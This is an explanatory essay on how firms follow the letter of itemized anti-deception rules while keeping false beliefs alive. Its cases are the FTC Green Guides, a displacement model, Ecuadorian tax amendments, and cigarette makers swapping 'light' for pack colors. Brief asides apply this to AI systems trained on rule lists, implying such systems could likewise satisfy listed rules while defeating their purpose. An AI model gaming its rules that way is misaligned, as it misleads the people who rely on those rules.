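# How Firms Work Around Itemized Rules on Deception, and What This Suggests for AI Systems Trained on Lists of Rules

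## What is itemized deception guidance, and what counts as gaming it?

Itemized deception guidance is a rule or official guide that names particular words, labels, formats or practices as forbidden, required or acceptable when a firm sells something. Examples include a ban on printing "light" on cigarette packs and a rule that an advertised room rate must include the cleaning fee. Such guidance usually supplements an open standard, which is a general prohibition, such as a ban on misleading consumers, that does not list specific violations. Regulators write the list mainly so that firms know in advance where the general ban applies.

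Firms can also see from the list which practices it leaves out. A firm that has to drop one misleading phrase can stop misleading people, or it can produce the same false belief another way, and an inspector who checks only for the phrase cannot tell which it did. "Gaming" the guidance means following its text while maintaining the false belief it was meant to end. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they train or instruct a model with a written list of dos and don'ts, which is one reason to study how firms respond to such lists.

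### The open standard: Section 5 and net impression

In the United States, the open standard is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, worked out the meaning of "deceptive" case by case for decades, then condensed those cases into a three-part test in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). First, something the seller says, omits or does must be likely to mislead consumers. Second, those consumers must be reasonable, given their situation, and not just unusually careless or credulous. Third, the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

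The first part of the test depends on an advertisement's net impression, which is what the advertisement as a whole leads a reasonable consumer to believe. The FTC described this as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." Accurate text lower down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Fine print or a pro forma disclaimer may also fail to correct a misleading claim. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A later enforcement statement, in the Federal Register (2016), applies the same reasoning to an advertisement's format.

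Under this standard, a seller is not liable for every odd reading of a claim. The 1983 statement quotes an older decision on the few people who might think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally doesn't pursue obvious puffery, or claims about taste and smell. But many claims fall between these and outright lies, and for those a firm has to guess how reasonable consumers will read its label. The FTC has to work this out too. It can sometimes identify an implied claim from the advertisement alone, but other times it needs outside evidence of what consumers took the advertisement to mean.

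### The Green Guides: from a ban to a list

Environmental marketing shows how a regulator gets from that standard to a list. Roscoe Starek, then an FTC commissioner, described the background in *The Alliance for Beverage Cartons and the Environment Symposium*, a speech he gave shortly after the agency revised its guidance in October 1996. In the late 1980s consumers became interested in the environmental qualities of products, and firms responded with many claims, some of them deceptive. Shoppers could seldom check these claims themselves. They couldn't tell from using an aerosol, for example, whether it harmed the ozone layer. States began to consider their own rules, and businesses, worried about meeting a different standard in each state, joined consumer groups in asking the FTC for national guidance.

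The result was the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (1992), usually called the Green Guides. The FTC revised them in 1996, 1998 and 2012. The 1996 version, which the Federal Register (1996) printed with the agency's reasons, has three layers.

At the top are four general principles for all environmental claims:

- Qualifications and disclosures should be clear and prominent enough to prevent deception.
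- A claim should make clear whether it refers to the product, the package or a part of either.
- A claim should not overstate a benefit, expressly or by implication.
- A comparison should make its basis clear.

Eight categories of claim come below these: general environmental benefit, degradable, compostable, recyclable, recycled content, source reduction (less material or less toxicity), refillable, and ozone safe or ozone friendly. Each category has examples of labels that would and would not be deceptive.

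Many of the examples include a safe harbor, which is wording or conduct that the guidance says will be treated as acceptable. For example, if 30% of the fiber in a greeting card comes from paper that consumers have used and 20% from factory paper that would otherwise have become waste, the seller may print "contains 50% recycled fiber." A firm with a similar card can use the same wording and expect it to be accepted. Safe harbors are optional, so a firm may qualify its claims in another way as long as the result does not deceive.

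The Guides explain how the agency expects to apply Section 5, but they are not law. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), the version now in force, states that the agency must still prove deception under the Act in any enforcement action. So a claim's legality under Section 5 depends on whether it is deceptive, not on whether it appears on the list.

The Guides cover claims that a firm makes directly or by implication, through words, symbols, logos, pictures, brand names or any other means. Their coverage of implied claims matters most for anyone thinking of working around them. The 1996 examples in the Federal Register include a brand name, "Eco-Safe," and a seal showing only a globe. Either can deceive if it leads buyers to expect benefits that the maker cannot substantiate. Another example is a package labeled "50% more recycled content than before,"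 whose maker had raised the recycled share from 2% to 3%. The label is arithmetically correct but gives a false impression. The FTC's current version goes further, with an invented advertisement that shows a laser printer in a bird's nest in a dense forest, above the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The agency classes the advertisement as deceptive even though it makes no express environmental claim.

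The list still has gaps. When the FTC announced the 2012 revision, it said that the Guides do not address "sustainable," "natural" or "organic," either because it lacked a basis for useful guidance or because it wanted to avoid duplicating or contradicting other agencies' rules. A misleading "sustainable" claim can still violate Section 5, but neither the firm nor the agency has a published example to argue from.

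The list has also grown more exact over time, which has its own drawback. In 1992 an unqualified "recyclable" claim could be deceptive if collection sites were not available to "a substantial majority" of consumers or communities, but the FTC gave no number. It now defines a substantial majority as at least 60%. It also set the "reasonably short period" in which a degradable item must break down at one year for anything that enters the solid waste stream. Exact numbers help firms plan, but they also let firms stop once they meet them. A package that 60% of buyers can recycle may be labeled "recyclable" without qualification, even though the other 40% can't recycle it.

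The Green Guides are harder to work around than a list of banned words would be, because their general principles and broad scope apply alongside the categories. Lawyers use the term "general clause" for an open standard that accompanies a list and covers what the list omits.

### Five responses to a new list

Suppose a firm sells a cleaning spray as "environmentally safe." The bottle is recycled plastic, but the solvents inside add to smog. The Green Guides treat a similar spray as a case of deception. Now suppose a regulator issues a one-line rule, simpler than the Guides: no cleaning product may carry the words "environmentally safe" unless the label also states which feature they refer to. The firm has five broad options.

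| Response | The label afterwards | Follows the text? | Do buyers still think the spray is harmless to the air? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | "Recycled bottle. Contents add to smog," in large type on the front | Yes | No |
| Letter compliance with a degraded execution | "Environmentally safe" across the front; "refers to bottle" in pale gray on the back | Yes | Yes |
| Move to an unlisted tactic | The phrase is gone; the spray is now called "Clear Sky" and shows a mountain lake | Yes | Yes |
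| Silence | No environmental statement, not even the true one about the bottle | Yes | Mostly no |
| Plain violation | "Environmentally safe," as before | No | Yes |

Only letter compliance and the move to an unlisted tactic are gaming. Letter compliance means following the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. Here the firm supplies the required statement but makes it useless through size, color and position. This would fail under the Green Guides because their first general principle requires a qualification to be clear and prominent. The one-line rule has no such requirement, which the firm exploits.

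With the "Clear Sky" label, the firm gives up the listed tactic altogether and uses an unlisted one, a way of misleading people that the guidance does not name. An unlisted tactic may well still be unlawful, as the example of the printer in the bird's nest shows. But the regulator now has to argue about what a picture of a lake conveys, which takes longer than pointing to two forbidden words.

Silence is harder to judge. If the firm withdraws a false claim and says nothing more, buyers are better off, but they also lose the true fact about the bottle, and the firm loses some of its reason to use recycled plastic. In a trade association's survey of its members during the review that led to the 1996 revision, 56% of those who replied thought the Guides had generally inhibited their use of environmental claims, according to the Federal Register. The association had an interest in looser rules.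 Its survey recorded only opinions and did not separate the true claims that members gave up from the false ones, but it does show that silence belongs on any list of responses.

These definitions don't depend on what the firm's managers intended. The marketing department may have picked the lake just because it liked it, but the effect on a buyer is the same, and intentions are hard to observe from outside. Whether the rule caused the firm to switch is a separate question that requires evidence.

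### What would show displacement

Displacement occurs when restricting a listed tactic causes firms to use an unlisted one more. To show it, a researcher must find that use of the listed tactic fell, use of an unlisted one rose, and consumers still held the false belief. The researcher also needs a comparison group to rule out other causes.

An invented example shows why the first two are not enough. Suppose 100 cleaning sprays are on sale, and over two years the one-line rule cuts the number labeled "environmentally safe" from 40 to 10. Over the same period, the number with nature names or photographs rises from 20 to 45. In a neighboring country without the rule, nature imagery rises from 20 sprays in 100 to 40 because it is in fashion. If the two markets would otherwise have moved together, fashion accounts for 20 of the 25 new nature labels and the rule for about five. The rule caused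 some displacement, but far less than the raw count suggests.

The false belief has to be measured separately, because a photograph may mislead fewer people than a flat statement does. Suppose half of shoppers thought the spray was harmless to the air before the rule. If only a fifth think so afterwards, and opinion in the neighboring country has not changed, the rule removed most of the false belief, even if many labels now show lakes. If half still think so, the rule changed the labels without correcting the belief.

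A real episode shows how easy it is to stop short of this. Starek told the Brussels audience that new variations on the general environmental claim began to appear after 1992, such as seals of approval and the phrase "environmentally preferable." The FTC added examples on both in 1996. The timing fits displacement, because the Guides had singled out vague phrases like "environmentally friendly" and vague seals appeared next. But the agency's Federal Register notice also mentions that Canada, Japan and a number of European countries had adopted official eco-seal programs, which could have made seals popular with American firms anyway. Choosing between the two explanations would require counts of seals from before and after 1992, and from a market without the Guides, along with some measure of what shoppers believed. The notice has none of these, so the episode is only suggestive evidence of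 displacement.

The second finding can also mislead, because no list specifies the unlisted tactics and the researcher has to decide what to count. Someone who checks enough features of enough labels after a rule takes effect will find one that became more common. The result is more convincing if the researcher named the likely substitute beforehand.

### Why low compliance is not gaming

A firm that games a rule passes an audit of the rule's text because it has removed the banned phrase or put the required statement somewhere on the label. Widespread gaming would therefore raise measured compliance, so a low compliance rate is poor evidence of gaming, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A low rate points to plain violation, which often happens because firms have not heard of the rule, are using up old labels, doubt that anyone will enforce it, or read it differently from the regulator.

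In the early years of the Green Guides, researchers at the University of Utah repeatedly audited the environmental claims on supermarket products. Starek reported that their first audit suggested compliance was not widespread, and that later audits found a significant improvement in how firms presented several types of claim. Starek presented the Guides as a success, and slow learning by firms would produce this pattern, but so would gaming if the auditors' checklist covered wording and left out pictures, brand names and type size. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to show shoppers the labels and ask what they then believe about the product.

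## Why would banning one deceptive tactic increase another?

A ban removes one way of creating a false belief, but the firm still profits from the belief. Suppose the maker of the cleaning spray prints "environmentally safe" on the bottle, along with a picture of a mountain lake. If the phrase has already convinced many shoppers that the spray is harmless to the air, the picture adds few sales. Once a regulator bans the phrase, fewer shoppers are already convinced and the picture adds more sales, so the firm has a reason to make it bigger. A small model shows how much of the deception removed by the ban is likely to return through other tactics.

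### A firm with two tactics

Let x1 be the amount of the listed tactic that the firm uses and x2 the amount of the unlisted one, both in units of the false belief they produce. Say that one unit means ten misled shoppers in every hundred. The total false belief is S = x1 + x2, and the firm's profit from it is

12S − S² − x1² − 2x2²

The numbers are invented. The 12S term is what misled buyers would bring in if each were worth the same. The S² term reduces this because the keenest buyers come first and each additional buyer is worth less. The last two terms are the costs of the tactics, such as design and advertising space. The unlisted tactic costs twice as much as the listed one at the same level of use.

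The firm does best when a little more of either tactic would bring in exactly what it costs. A little more of either brings in 12 − 2S per unit. Increasing x1 costs 2x1 per unit, so x1 = 6 − S, and increasing x2 costs 4x2 per unit, so x2 = 3 − S/2. Adding the two equations gives S = 9 − 1.5S, so S = 3.6, with x1 = 2.4 and x2 = 1.2.

Suppose the regulator bans the listed tactic and the firm obeys. With x1 at zero, S equals x2, and the firm sets 12 − 2x2 equal to 4x2, which gives x2 = 2. The listed tactic fell by 2.4 and the unlisted one rose by 0.8. The displacement rate is the rise in the unlisted tactic divided by the fall in the listed one, which here is one third. Total false belief still drops from 3.6 to 2, or from 36 misled shoppers in a hundred to 20, so the ban works, even though someone who measured only the unlisted tactic would see it increase by two-thirds.

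### How cheap the substitute is

The result changes if deception is cheap. The table shows the same calculation with both cost terms cut to a tenth, as might happen when the tactics are text and images on a web page. It also shows the result without the S² term, when every misled buyer is worth the same.

| Version | x1 before | x2 before | S before | S after (all x2) | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
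| Original costs | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2 | 33% |
| Costs cut to a tenth | 3.75 | 1.875 | 5.625 | 5 | 83% |
| Original costs, no S² term | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0% |

When tactics are cheap, the ban only reduces the share of shoppers who hold the false belief from 56% to 50%. Without the S² term, the ban doesn't change how much the firm uses the lake, because the phrase never reduced what the firm could earn from it.

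The displacement rate in the last column is given by b / (b + c), where b is the number in front of S² and c is the number in front of x2². The cost of the listed tactic affects how much deception there was to ban, but it isn't in the formula. The share that returns depends on how cheaply the unlisted tactic produces the same belief, relative to how fast the value of the belief tails off.

The formula also keeps the rate below 100% whenever the unlisted tactic costs something to use. But a ban can still increase the number of misled shoppers if the substitute has a set-up cost. Suppose the unlisted tactic costs 14 to develop and 0.2x2² to use, while the listed one costs x1² as before. Without a ban, the firm earns the most, 18, by setting x1 = 3 and not developing the unlisted tactic. The ban makes the development cost worth paying, and the firm then does best by setting x2 = 5. The number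 of misled shoppers rises from 30 in a hundred to 50.

Firms differ a lot in how much it costs them to replace a banned tactic. Lauren Willis, in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), argues that rules on product design are easiest to evade where a firm can change the product without refitting an assembly line, as with contract terms and financial products. When American lawmakers tried to eliminate payday loans (small, expensive loans due at the borrower's next payday), some lenders sold overpriced insurance or "membership plans" with the loan. Others lent slightly more, or for slightly longer, than the legal definition covered. One lender told its shareholders that if it lost a court case over its methods in Ohio, it would have to alter its loan product there. These rules were about price more than deception, and Willis gives examples without reporting how often lenders evaded the rules.

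This substitution has been measured in tax, where hiding a dollar of revenue lowers a firm's tax bill as much as inventing a dollar of cost. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012. The firms had reported less revenue than the authority found in records from other sources, such as their business customers and credit card companies. The authority could not check costs nearly as well. Firms that amended their returns raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added, so they owed little more tax. The line they adjusted most often was "Other Administrative Costs."

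Several of Carrillo and colleagues' findings fit poorly with the innocent explanation that firms had honestly forgotten both some sales and the costs of making them. Over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had at first reported no revenue at all. Firms that amended their returns added 93 cents of revenue per dollar of the gap when the notice stated the authority's own figure, but only 36 cents when it didn't. In the model, a rate of 96% requires a substitute that costs almost nothing to use, and a vague expense that nobody is likely to check comes close. The 96% rate should not be applied to advertising, though, and only 10–20% of the notified firms amended their returns at all.

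### Paying for only some of the work

Economists had already studied the same problem in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher with limited energy moves it toward the tests. (A later theorem about AI systems with incomplete goals has a similar structure.)

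Their formula for the best bonus starts with the value of more basic teaching and subtracts the value of the other teaching it crowds out. The amount crowded out per unit of basic teaching corresponds to the displacement rate. If we treat the S² term in the spray example as a cost, this ratio is one third.

The same subtraction shows whether a ban reduces harm overall. For each unit of the listed tactic that the ban removes, the net benefit is the harm from that unit minus the displacement rate times the harm from a unit of the unlisted substitute. At a displacement rate of one third, the ban backfires only if the substitute is more than three times as harmful per unit. At 83%, it backfires if the substitute is more than about 1.2 times as harmful, which could easily happen if, say, the new label also misled people about safety.

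The activities compete for different reasons in the two cases, however. The teacher's two kinds of teaching compete for effort, since an hour spent on one is not available for the other. The spray maker's phrase and lake compete because they influence the same belief. So the two-tactic model gives no reason to expect that banning a green claim will lead to, for example, a smaller bottle. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model could explain such a change, because marketing staff who no longer write green claims have time for other work. Their model also allows for tasks that help each other, so banning one can reduce the other. For example, if a bold headline were banned, a footnote whose only purpose was to make it defensible would disappear too.

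Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage when an essential part of the job can't be measured, because a worker who gains nothing by favoring one task over another will divide the time as asked. A regulator can't remove a seller's incentive in the same way, because the seller keeps the profit from every misled buyer.

### Creative compliance

Researchers in law and society reached a similar idea by interviewing lawyers, accountants and regulators. Drawing partly on work with Christopher Whelan, McBarnet (2001) called deliberate gaming "creative compliance" in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*.

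For example, financial firms avoided British national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying part of their staff's salaries in shares, which were exempt and which staff could sell at once. The government then extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognized exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but wasn't traded on a recognized exchange. In the model's terms, the shares were x1, the wine was x2 and the untaxed salary was S. The wine cost little more to arrange than the shares, which suggests a high displacement rate, although McBarnet doesn't report how much pay moved into wine.

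McBarnet argues that creative compliance requires both gaps in the law and people who regard the law as "a material to be worked on" and have the money or expertise to do that work.

By contrast, some people break a rule's strict terms but justify this as within its purpose. Meers et al. (2023) studied people who did this under COVID-19 lockdown rules and named it "creative non-compliance." Similarly, a seller might print a banned phrase next to a large, clear and accurate explanation. An inspector would record a violation, but buyers might not be misled.

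### Ignorance, reputation and the general clause

The model assumes that a firm knows the rule, obeys it and has no other concerns. If half the firms in a market have never heard of the ban, they change nothing, so the average fall in the listed tactic is 1.2 instead of 2.4, and the average rise in the unlisted one is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Their ignorance weakens the ban, but the displacement rate is still one third, provided the researcher divides the rise by the actual fall and not by the fall the regulator hoped for.

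Concern for reputation can reduce deception while raising the displacement rate. A firm that fears exposure may find each further misled customer more dangerous than the last, which we can represent by doubling the S² term. This firm misleads fewer people than the original one both before the ban (S = 2.25) and after it (S = 1.5), but its displacement rate is 50%, compared with 33% for the original. A high rate can therefore come from a relatively careful firm, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how much deception remains. Reputation also matters only if customers eventually find out, which they seldom do about smog, and competition doesn't reliably restrain deception where reputation fails to, as hidden fees show.

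Fear of the general clause discourages the unlisted tactic more directly, by adding an expected penalty. Suppose the firm in the original example expects to pay 4 in penalties, on average, for each unit of x2. After the ban it chooses x2 = 1.33 instead of 2. If it expects to pay 12, it doesn't use the tactic at all. These figures combine the size of a penalty with the chance of having to pay it, and the chance may be small. Willis notes that enforcement of general bans on deception depends largely on complaints, so it misses many victims who don't complain.

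British company accounts show how firms and enforcers respond to a general clause. In the 1980s many companies kept debts out of their group accounts by placing them in a firm that they controlled but that fell outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. The definition depended on who owned more than half the equity and who controlled the board's composition. A company could avoid it by owning exactly half the equity, appointing exactly half the directors, and giving its own directors two votes each. In 1989 Parliament adopted a much broader definition based on actual control. Some companies responded by setting up joint ventures split 50-50 and saying that neither partner had control.

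Under the new accounting regime, the enforcement panel could also apply a general principle, that accounts must be "true and fair," which overrode the specific rules. When McBarnet wrote, about ten years later, the panel had never used it against creative compliance. Uncertainty about such a power can make firms cautious for a while, but McBarnet warns that the power soon stops deterring them if nobody uses it.

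### Displacement without intent

In the model, a firm can find the more profitable label by trial and error, without anyone planning an evasion. Suppose the spray maker tests slightly different labels every month and keeps the one that earns most. Before the ban, with x2 at 1.2, a slightly bigger lake adds nothing to profit. After the phrase is removed, the same change adds profit at a rate of 4.8 per unit. The label with the bigger lake therefore earns more in the next test, and the firm keeps enlarging the lake until x2 reaches 2. This can happen even if the staff know nothing about the rule except which phrase they had to delete.

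Many online businesses design their pages in much this way. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) traces manipulative interfaces partly to "growth hacking," in which companies constantly run experiments to gain users. *Deception by Design* (Willis, 2020) argues that when deception is profitable, algorithms that design marketing only for profit will inevitably deceive. "Inevitably" is a bit strong, since the algorithm has to try a deceptive version before it can keep one. But it may try thousands of versions, so it can find a deceptive one that works without anyone having to think of it.

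Most American laws against deceptive business practices do not require intent, but intent affects what a regulator can prove and which solutions might help. Emails that reveal a plan to mislead are powerful evidence in court, and an automated test may leave none. The change of attitude that McBarnet recommends might influence the lawyers who thought of the wine, but it wouldn't affect a program that picks the best-selling label. Willis proposes that when customers hold false beliefs that matter to a purchase, courts should presume that the business that profited caused those beliefs, unless it can show another source. Businesses would then have a reason to make accurate customer beliefs a constraint on what their software optimizes.

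## What happened when cigarette makers could no longer say "light"?

American cigarette makers worked around a test before they had to work around a list of banned words. In the late 1960s the FTC adopted a standard test in which a machine smoked each brand the same way and measured the tar and nicotine. Under the agency's guidance, printing the results on packs and in advertisements did not violate the FTC Act.

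After the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, cigarette makers promoted "light" varieties that scored well on the machine test for tar. Small holes in the filter let air mix with the smoke, so the machine collected less tar from each puff (Alpert, Carpenter and Connolly, 2017). But smokers puffed harder or more often, smoked more cigarettes, or covered some of the holes, sometimes without knowing it, so the readings were a poor guide to what they inhaled. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute confirmed that light cigarettes were no less harmful than others, but by then many smokers had switched to them instead of quitting.

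*US smokers' beliefs, experiences and perceptions of different cigarette variants* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2016) explains that the added air also cools the smoke, so a ventilated cigarette feels easier on the throat. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother*, a survey of 1,753 South Korean smokers in 2010, found that people who thought light cigarettes were smoother had about 45 times the odds of also thinking, wrongly, that they were less harmful. One survey can't show which belief came first. But if the smoother feeling helps cause the belief about harm, a ban on words doesn't remove the ventilation that produces that feeling.

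The FTC withdrew its guidance in December 2008, and makers took the numbers off their packs. They could still print the word "light."

### From Lights to Gold

Congress restricted the use of "light" in June 2009, in the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The U.S. Code section titled *Modified risk tobacco products* prohibits selling a tobacco product whose label or advertising uses "light," "mild," "low," or "similar descriptors" unless the maker first convinces the FDA that the product meets the law's health tests. The ban took effect for existing brands on June 22, 2010.

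Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights as Marlboro Gold and Marlboro Ultra Lights as Marlboro Silver. The International Business Times reported that a flier assured retailers that "the product remains the same." Two weeks before the ban took effect, the president of an anti-smoking group had already described the new names and asked the FDA to act. *Ban on Deceptive Cigarette Labels 'Light' and 'Low-Tar' Takes Effect June 22* (Myers, 2010) also says that cigarette makers had used color in the same way in other countries. Researchers who later counted color names were therefore testing a substitute that critics had already identified.

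Alpert builds on an earlier study by two of its three authors. That study used four sources: Philip Morris's manual for retailers, manufacturers' annual reports to Massachusetts, a telephone survey of 510 smokers, and sales data from store scanners. Among Marlboro, Camel and Newport cigarettes, the number of varieties with "light" or a similar word in the name fell from 35 to zero, while the number called Blue, Gold or Silver rose from three to 33. According to the Massachusetts reports, the amount of air let in by the filters did not change significantly in 30 Philip Morris varieties that got new names.

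So 30 color names replaced 35 banned ones, or 86%. That figure counts labels, but a displacement rate has to count the false belief that the labels produce. The early study measured whether smokers could still find their cigarettes, not what they believed about them. A year after the ban, 92% said they could easily identify their usual brand. Half of those surveyed smoked full-flavor cigarettes, whose names contained no banned word, but the figure was nearly as high among smokers of the renamed varieties.

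The survey also asked smokers for the main color of their pack, and 68% got it right. The groups differed more on this question: 80% of full-flavor smokers answered correctly, compared with 52% of ultralight smokers. Some may have been looking at the pack while they answered. A smoker can also know that Marlboro Lights now come in a gold pack without thinking that they are safer.

Sales barely changed. The "light" varieties of the three brands had 34% and 33% of the market in the two quarters before the ban, and the same products, matched by barcode, had 31% and 30% in the two quarters after it.

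### Six years of data

Half a year of sales is too short to judge a ban, so Alpert studied the question again using data from a longer period. The main method was an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a policy and tests whether the level or slope changed when the policy began. This helps separate the effect of the ban from a decline that was already under way.

The varieties remained physically different after they were renamed. Ventilation in the former lights rose by only 1.4 percentage points after the ban, and it did not rise in the former ultralights. Low-tar cigarettes, those with a machine-measured tar level of 12 milligrams or less, held between 50% and 60% of the market from 1998 to 2013, and the ban had no detectable effect on their share. This analysis could have missed a modest change because it used one figure a year and covered only three full years after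 the ban.

In a federal survey of about 70,000 people a year, the share of current smokers who smoked any kind of light cigarette averaged 61.6% before the ban and 56.4% after it. But Alpert found no detectable effect of the ban after adjusting for the existing downward trend and for smokers' backgrounds.

The share of smokers who reported smoking full-flavor cigarettes stayed between 38% and 40% from 2006 to 2010, then jumped to about 44% in 2011 and remained there. Some smokers may have left light cigarettes because of the ban. Others may have kept smoking the same cigarettes but stopped calling them "light" once the word was gone from the pack. The stable market share of low-tar cigarettes favors the second explanation, because market share doesn't depend on what smokers call their cigarettes.

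Alpert also found no detectable change in the share of new smokers who started on light cigarettes, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds after the ban to a rise of three-quarters.

Neither study has a comparison group that the ban didn't affect, because the ban applied to the whole country at once. Comparing results with the trend from before the ban is a weaker substitute, because anything else that changed in 2010 could look like an effect of the ban or hide one.

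Unchanged sales are also weak evidence that people remained deceived. In 2009, about 60% of smokers smoked some kind of light cigarette, but only 20% of smokers in *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* agreed that light cigarettes were less harmful. Some may have been reluctant to admit the belief, but many probably bought light cigarettes for the taste or out of habit, and would have kept buying them even if the ban had corrected every false belief about health.

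### What smokers believed

Yong and colleagues surveyed American smokers repeatedly from 2002 to 2013. The belief that light cigarettes are less harmful declined until 2005, recovered after 2006 and then leveled off, with no clear change after the ban. In 2013, 12% of smokers still thought their own brand was less harmful than others. After the ban, more smokers of light cigarettes relied on pack color as a guide to taste, and 45% did so by 2013. That share stayed about the same among smokers of regular cigarettes.

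Earlier bans abroad show why a comparison group matters. False beliefs about light cigarettes fell briefly after Britain banned the terms in 2003 and Australia in 2006. According to Yong and colleagues, these beliefs also fell in the United States, which had no ban at the time but had several well-publicized court cases about light cigarettes. The researchers attributed most of the British and Australian decline to the publicity campaigns that accompanied the bans.

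Thailand's experience was more encouraging. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* found that after Thailand banned the word in 2007, fewer smokers believed light cigarettes were less harmful. The belief declined most among poorer and less educated people. The study followed only Thailand, so it can't rule out other causes.

In the United States, makers replaced the banned word "light" with pack colors, which the rule didn't list, and many smokers kept the false belief. This looks like displacement, but smokers may have kept the belief from memory rather than because of the colors. Someone who came to believe in 1995 that Marlboro Lights were safer could still believe it in 2011 without being misled again, and could use the gold pack just to find the same cigarettes. If memory is the main reason the belief persists, it should be weak among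 people who started smoking after the word disappeared.

More than a decade after the ban, Seidenberg, Yoon and colleagues showed pairs of Marlboro packs to 4,074 tobacco users aged 15 to 24 for *Perceptions of Marlboro Gold and Silver among Youth and Young Adults*. On average, participants rated neither Gold nor Silver as less harmful than Red, but they rated Silver as less addictive and both as easier to inhale. Fewer than 5% of the smokers among them used "lights" when asked to name the Gold pack.

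*Shedding 'light' on cigarette pack design* (Mercincavage, Albelda and colleagues) compared 49 adults who smoked Marlboro Gold with 191 who smoked Marlboro Red. The Gold smokers were more likely to believe, wrongly, that their cigarettes had less tar and nicotine than regular ones, but urine tests found no significant difference in how much nicotine the two groups absorbed. The Gold smokers had chosen their brand themselves, so they may have held this belief before they bought a gold pack.

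Memory therefore probably explains a good part of what happened after 2010, and the ban may have done more for later smokers than the early studies could detect. But color can still harm new smokers if they think a silver pack is less addictive. The names of cigarette varieties may also matter. *Systematic misperceptions* (Sanders, Havermans and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of 1,354 people, concluded that they still affect how harmful young adults think the cigarettes are.

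### The general clause and the "new product" case

The American ban extends beyond three listed words and "similar descriptors." The U.S. Code also covers any tobacco product whose label or advertising "represents explicitly or implicitly" that it is less harmful than another or exposes the smoker to less of a substance, as well as any other action a maker directs at consumers that would reasonably be expected to create such a belief. This general wording is broad enough to cover a color name if the FDA can show what the name conveys.

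The FDA objected to the most obvious link between the old names and the new ones, a notice that Philip Morris put on Marlboro Lights packs shortly before the ban to tell smokers about the change. The agency said the notice could lead smokers to apply their mistaken beliefs about Lights to the gold pack. The practice soon ended, but the gold pack stayed on sale.

The FDA tried to regulate the renamed brands through a different part of the law, which requires a maker to get approval before selling a "new tobacco product." The easier way to get approval is to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market in February 2007. In 2011 the agency proposed that a label is part of the product, so changing the label creates a new product. By 2015 it had dropped that argument, but it still held that a sufficiently distinct label made a product new. For example, changing the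 background from green to red might be enough, while changing it from white to cream might not.

The leading tobacco companies sued, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them on labels in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016). The court noted that Congress had used the word "label" or a variant of it about 150 times in the law, but never in its definition of a new tobacco product, which refers only to physical features. (It sided with the FDA on quantity, so selling the same product in a different amount does create a new product.)

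The FDA probably lost less than it seems. Under its 2015 guidance, a maker that changed only the label could file a short report certifying this, without sending in the old label or the new one. The agency would have learned which brands had new names without examining whether the names misled anyone. The US District Court for the District of Columbia also pointed out that the FDA could act more directly, either by issuing a regulation that required makers to get approval for statements on their labels or by enforcing the ban on unapproved claims of reduced risk.

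When the FDA uses the general clause against one phrase at a time, companies can switch to another phrase. After the agency warned some companies about the phrase "100% natural additive-free tobacco," they replaced it with "tobacco ingredients: tobacco & water," according to Lavake, Talbot and Wackowski (2025). The agency then had to consider whether the new phrase had the same effect.

### Plain packaging

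A ban on descriptors prohibits certain words on a pack and leaves the rest to the maker. Under plain packaging, the government specifies how the pack must look, and the maker controls only what the rules leave open. Australia's 2011 law requires a drab dark brown pack and sets its shape, its size, the way it opens and the appearance of the brand name. Makers can still use the word "gold" even though they can no longer use a gold pack.

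When new European rules prohibited certain variety names, British cigarette makers changed most of them to colors or to words such as "original," according to *Cigarette brand diversity and price changes during the implementation of plain packaging*. "Smooth" became "sky blue" or "bright blue," and "menthol" became "green." Britain then introduced plain packs, so the color names were printed on brown packs.

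British rules also left makers more freedom over the pack's shape than Australian rules did. *Adolescents' perceptions of standardised cigarette packaging design and brand variant name post-implementation* found that teenagers in Scotland disliked the plain packs overall, but that slim packs and packs with beveled or rounded edges appealed to them more.

Plain packs can make smoking look more harmful, depending on details such as color. *Is Consumer Response to Plain/Standardised Tobacco Packaging Consistent with Framework Convention*, a review of studies from before most countries adopted plain packs, reports a British experiment in which people rated plain white packs as less harmful than branded ones, and plain brown packs as at least as harmful. These ratings compare one style of pack with another, whereas the false belief about light cigarettes was that one variety of a brand is safer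 than another. Color names still let smokers tell the varieties apart.

Uruguay dealt with this by limiting each brand to a single variety, so a maker can't sell a "gold" version beside a "red" one. Alpert also suggests the FDA could regulate filter ventilation, which would address the smoother smoke as well as the name on the pack.

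## How did green marketing change once particular words were restricted?

American cigarette makers gave up the word "light" and used colors instead. Rules on environmental words usually also let firms keep a word if they explain it or change the product to make it true. A study of displacement in green marketing therefore has to separate firms that switched to a new word from firms that improved the claim or the product. The evidence comes from American labels and advertisements since 1992, European investment funds in 2024 and 2025, and a European ban on vague green claims that has applied since September 2026.

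### Supermarket labels after the first Green Guides

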